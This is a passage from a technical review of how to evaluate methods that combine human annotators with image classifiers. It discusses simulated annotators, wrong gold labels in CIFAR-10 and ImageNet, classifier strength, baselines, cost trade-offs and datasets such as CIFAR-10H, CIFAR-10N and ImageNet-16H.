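Researchers can test the choice of annotators on real people if they change the pool from image to image. For each test image, the pool is a random handful of the 51 or so workers who labelled it. Each worker's confusion matrix is estimated from that worker's labels on other images, reserved for this purpose. If half the images are reserved, each worker has about ten labels per class for estimation, so the matrices need a good prior. ImageNet-16H is less suitable because each person gave 200 labels, which is about three for each combination of the 16 classes and four noise levels.

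### Simulated annotators

Mallela and colleagues instead simulated fixed teams for PLACO, using the real labels only to make the mistakes plausible:

1. Give the annotator an accuracy a, between 30% and 90%.
2. For each image, calculate the share of real workers who chose each class.
3. With probability a, answer with the gold label.
4. Otherwise, discard the votes for the gold label, rescale the other shares to sum to 1, and draw a wrong answer from them. If no worker chose a wrong class, draw one evenly from all the wrong classes.

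Suppose 50 workers labelled a picture of a deer, and 40 chose "deer", 8 "dog" and 2 "horse". A simulated annotator with 60% accuracy answers "deer" 60% of the time, "dog" 32% and "horse" 8%.

The recipe reproduces which mistakes people make on an image, but not how their error rate varies between images, because a is the same for every image. The version of A described earlier is right on 98% of clear pictures and 62% of dim ones. If the two kinds are equally common, three such annotators are all wrong on 2.7% of images, compared with 0.8% for three simulated annotators with the same average accuracy of 80%. The simulation therefore exaggerates how much several labels help.

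Real labels show this kind of shared difficulty. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected three labels for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, creating a dataset called CIFAR-10N. Each of the three sets of labels was wrong on 17% to 18% of images. If the errors had been independent, all three labels would have been right on 55.8% of images, but the published figures imply 59.8%. They also imply that all three people gave the same wrong label on about 0.5% of images, which is roughly how often independent errors would make all three labels wrong, whether or not they matched. Some of these images may have wrong gold labels.

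Simulated annotators can also correctly label images that no real person can recognise. The landscape with the gold label "deer" confused nearly everyone, but a simulated annotator with 90% accuracy labels it "deer" 90% of the time. If a gold label is wrong, simulated annotators usually repeat the error, which is then scored as correct.

The simulated annotators also differ only in overall accuracy, because they all draw their mistakes from the same votes. None is especially good at birds or bad at trucks, so an experiment with them can't show whether it helps to match people to images.

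Assuming constant accuracy distorts the relationship between people and the classifier less. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared the CIFAR-10N labels with the predictions of 13 networks. Both people and networks were less accurate on images that people disagreed about more. The networks' accuracy rose in step with their confidence (a slope of 1.00), while people's accuracy hardly rose with the networks' confidence (0.11). People were less accurate than the networks overall, but more accurate on images where the networks had low confidence.

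To restore shared difficulty, the program can take the odds that a real worker labelled an image correctly and multiply them by a constant for each annotator, rather than giving the annotator the same accuracy on every image. With a constant of one half, the simulated annotator has a 96% chance of being correct on an image that 98% of workers labelled correctly, and a 45% chance on one that 62% labelled correctly. The researcher adjusts the constant until the annotator's average accuracy reaches the target. If every worker labelled an image correctly, the program needs to add a small imaginary count of mistakes to keep the odds finite.

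### Wrong gold labels

Some of the gold labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged image to five people. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three people agreed with it. By this standard, 54 of the 275 flagged labels in CIFAR-10's test set were wrong, or 0.54% of the set's 10,000 labels. The true number may be higher, since nobody checked the unflagged images. But a majority agreed on a specific replacement for only 18 of the 54, and for most of the others, people couldn't agree on what the picture showed.

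The same procedure found errors in 5.83% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set. ImageNet-16H takes its gold labels from ImageNet, but its error rate is probably lower because its 16 classes are so broad that confusing one breed of dog with another doesn't make a label wrong.

The best systems in earlier sections got between 98% and 99% on CIFAR-10H, so a 0.54% error rate in the gold labels could account for a quarter to a half of their remaining mistakes. The same error rate is negligible for a method that is right 90% of the time.

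Wrong gold labels can also make independent errors look dependent. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, an annotator is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 5 of 10,000 images. But if both correctly identify the 18 images with a clear replacement label, scoring them against the wrong gold labels adds 18 joint mistakes that neither made. Researchers who test for independence on CIFAR-10H should correct or remove these images first.

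Replacing the gold labels with the workers' majority vote is a poor solution. Lefort and colleagues report that the majority vote matches the gold label on 99.2% of images, so the switch would change 0.8% of the labels, more than Northcutt and colleagues found to be wrong. It would also overstate the annotators' accuracy, since their own votes would help decide the labels they are scored against.

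### The strength of the classifier

The choice of classifier can determine whether human annotators seem worth paying. PLACO's experiments used a classifier that was right on 56.74% of CIFAR-10H images, very low for this dataset. In *Rethinking Vision Architectures with Gated Linear Attention and KAN* (2026), a research model reached 93.62% after pretraining only on ImageNet-100, a small part of ImageNet. An ordinary Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 98.16% in *Effective Fine-Tuning of Vision Transformers with Low-Rank Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification* (2025). *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) quotes 99.50% from the original Vision Transformer paper.

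A network with 99.50% accuracy makes 50 mistakes on the test set, fewer than the 54 doubtful gold labels, so it must agree with some of those labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced wrong gold labels more often than smaller ones did. CIFAR-10 can hardly measure further progress by such a network, with or without human help.

The next table shows how quickly the case for asking about every image weakens. Its last column assumes that annotators never make mistakes, so real annotators would need an even higher price:

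| Classifier | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Mistakes per 100 images | Lowest price of a mistake, in label fees, that justifies a label on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLACO's network | 56.74% | 43.3 | 2.3 |
| Model pretrained on ImageNet-100 | 93.62% | 6.4 | 16 |
| Fine-tuned Vision Transformer | 98.16% | 1.8 | 54 |
| Original Vision Transformer | 99.50% | 0.5 | 200 |

A weak classifier therefore hides the main fault of a method that requests labels too often. In the running example, buying labels from both annotators is worthwhile on image 1 but not on image 2. A policy of always buying both labels will look better the more images like image 1 the test set contains.

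With a strong classifier, most labels can't change the answer. Suppose an annotator is right 95% of the time on ten classes, with evenly spread errors. As the section on fees explained, their label can change the answer only if the runner-up has at least 0.6% of the leader's probability. If the runner-up has all the remaining probability, no single label from this annotator can change the answer once the classifier is more than 99.4% sure. If the nine other classes share the remaining probability equally, the limit is 95%.

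A label that can change the answer may still be worth very little. When the classifier gives its top class 99% and the second class 1%, this annotator's label raises expected accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, so it is worth buying only if a mistake costs at least 250 times the annotator's fee.

People can be useful even when they are less accurate than the classifier, as long as the gap isn't too large. Steyvers and colleagues studied when a person paired with a network outperforms both a pair of people and a pair of networks. They estimated the correlation between confidence scores at about 0.4 for a person and a network, and about 0.7 for two people or two networks. The lower correlation favours mixed pairs, but only within a fairly narrow range of accuracies.

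Their formula gives a rough estimate of how accurate a person must be to help a network more than a second, equally accurate network would. With 16 classes and the correlations they use for their prediction (0.33 between a person and a network, 0.71 between two networks), the person must be right at least 78% of the time if the networks are right 95% of the time. The formula assumes that both parties supply a full set of confidence scores, so an annotator who gives only a label would have to be more accurate than that.

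### Splitting the data

A sound experiment uses separate images for training the classifier, estimating the temperature and confusion matrices, choosing settings such as thresholds, and final testing. On CIFAR-10, the researcher can train the classifier on the usual 50,000 training images and divide the 10,000 CIFAR-10H images among the other three steps.

Some classifiers have been trained on the test images. Peterson and colleagues, for example, trained networks on the CIFAR-10H labels because the mix of human answers made the networks generalise better. Researchers have to use different images for such a network's final test, or train several versions and test each one only on images left out of its training.

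ImageNet-16H contains 1,200 photographs, each at four noise levels. A random split of the 4,800 images would put versions of the same photograph in both the estimation and the test data, so all four versions should go in the same set. Mallela and colleagues report 2,500 training instances, which is more than the number of photographs, so their training data must contain several versions of some of them.

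### Baselines

A new method may beat the classifier for reasons unrelated to its main idea. Each baseline below tests a simpler explanation for the gain:

| Baseline | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | The labels add nothing |
| Best single annotator, merged with the classifier | One good person is enough |
| Everyone, merged by Bayes' rule | The gain comes from having many labels |
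| Random set of annotators with the same total fee | The gain comes from spending more |
| Set with the highest expected net score | A direct calculation does as well |
| Second classifier merged with the first | Any additional evidence would help |

Paat and Shen compare their method with a random set of annotators, matched on the average number of people consulted. When annotators charge different fees, the two must be matched on total cost instead.

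The researcher has to pick the best annotator using the estimation data. If 15 annotators are all right 95% of the time and each labels 200 test images, the top scorer will get about 97.5% on average, by luck. Picking the best annotator from the test results would therefore set a baseline higher than any annotator's true accuracy.

When the annotators are simulated, the researcher can find the set of annotators with the highest expected net score twice, once with the estimated confusion matrices and once with the true ones. The difference between the two results shows how much estimation errors lower the net score.

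### Comparing methods at several prices

Comparing methods on accuracy alone favours those that buy more labels. It is better to plot accuracy against the average fee per image as the budget or the penalty for a mistake varies. If one method's curve is above another's at every fee, that method is better whatever the penalty, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on the penalty.

The running example shows how the ranking can change. The table gives the total cost of mistakes and fees over the three images, with the lowest in each column in bold:

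| Policy | Expected mistakes | Fees | Mistake costs 0.2 | Mistake costs 0.5 | Mistake costs 1 | Mistake costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.80 | 0 | **0.16** | 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| A on image 1 only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0.60 | 2.60 |
| Asking one at a time | 0.37 | 0.185 | 0.26 | 0.37 | **0.56** | **2.04** |
| A and B on every image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 2.25 |

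Asking both annotators about every image is never the best of these policies, but each of the others is best for some penalty for a mistake. The policies in the table are fixed, but a method that takes the penalty into account should choose its policy again whenever the penalty changes.

On CIFAR-10H, pricing a mistake at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the fee for one label would cover a wide range of applications. At the rate Peterson and colleagues paid, these prices are 7.5 cents, 75 cents and $7.50.

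### Counting the labels used for estimation

Estimating confusion matrices also costs money, because annotators must label the training images. PLACO's accuracy-cost plot for CIFAR-10H uses 5,000 training images, which would require 75,000 labels if each of 15 annotators labeled all of them. PLACO's cost calculation adds up only the fees of the annotators it selects for each new image, so the plot appears to leave out the cost of these labels.

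The estimation labels add 15 labels per image when spread over the 5,000 remaining CIFAR-10H images, as many as asking the whole pool about each one. This doesn't affect the comparison between PLACO and Singh and colleagues' greedy rule, since both need the matrices, but the classifier alone and a majority vote don't need them. If PLACO drops a third of the annotators, it saves five labels per image compared with a majority vote of all 15. It would have to process 15,000 images to save as many labels as estimation used.

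A smaller estimation set is often better. With 100 gold images per annotator, 15 annotators supply 1,500 labels, or only 0.3 extra labels per image over the same 5,000 images. A researcher can show the trade-off by repeating the experiment with estimation sets of several sizes and counting the estimation labels each time. The report should also give the number of images over which it spreads those labels, since a system that will label a million images can use a much larger estimation set than one that will label a thousand.

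### Repeated runs

Results depend on how the data is split, which labels the program draws and, for PLACO, the random fees, so each run should redraw all of these. Mallela and colleagues averaged over 10 runs, and Paat and Shen used between 10 and 100.

More runs can't make up for a small dataset, because every run reuses the same images. Paat and Shen usually tested on 720 ImageNet-16H images. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error from the choice of images is 1.1 percentage points.

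Comparing methods on the same images and the same drawn labels makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose two methods are each right on about 98% of 5,000 images. The first is right on 30 images that the second gets wrong, and the second is right on 10 that the first gets wrong, so their accuracies differ by 0.4 percentage points. This difference is only 1.4 standard errors if the researcher treats the two accuracies as separate measurements, but about 3.2 if the researcher counts only the 40 images on which the methods disagree.

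### Datasets that leave more for people to add

CIFAR-10H is unusually easy. Lefort and colleagues note that the makers of CIFAR-10 removed most of the difficult images, and that fewer than 20 of the 2,571 workers look like spammers. CIFAR-10N uses the same kind of photograph, but its workers were right only about 82% of the time, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10H. Wei and colleagues paid a base rate of 0.3 cents per label and didn't use gold labels to approve or reject work, which may explain part of the difference. CIFAR-10N is a better test of a method for handling unreliable annotators, though a modern classifier would still make few mistakes for them to correct.

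Human help is most useful at the lowest noise level in ImageNet-16H. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) found that people were more accurate than the networks it tested at that level, although newer networks might outperform people.

Lefort and colleagues also used music clips from ten genres, with up to seven labels per clip. Networks trained on those labels classified only 60% to 65% of test clips correctly. Merging the human labels with Dawid and Skene's method gave the correct genre for 77.5% of the training clips, so people can probably improve accuracy much more on these clips than on CIFAR-10H. The dataset is small, with 1,000 clips and 44 workers.

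Disagreement among annotators isn't enough to make a dataset suitable. *Human-in-the-loop* (Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes So2Sat LCZ42, a set of satellite images that experts sorted by type of land cover and building. Each image in the paper's analysis has 11 expert votes, and the experts agreed unanimously on 77% of the images. But researchers commonly use the majority vote as the true label, which makes it impossible to show that the majority was wrong. ChaosSNLI has 100 votes on each of 1,514 pairs of sentences, where people judge whether one sentence follows from the other. For one pair, the votes split 34, 31 and 35 among the three possible answers, so no answer is clearly right and counting mistakes makes little sense.

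People add the most when they know something the classifier doesn't. HAM10000, the skin lesion dataset in Nalisnick and colleagues' simulation, has patient details as well as images, but researchers would have to repeat the experiment with real clinicians to test this. To test the choice of annotators as well, they would need the same clinicians to label every test image, and gold labels from a source other than those clinicians' opinions, such as biopsies.
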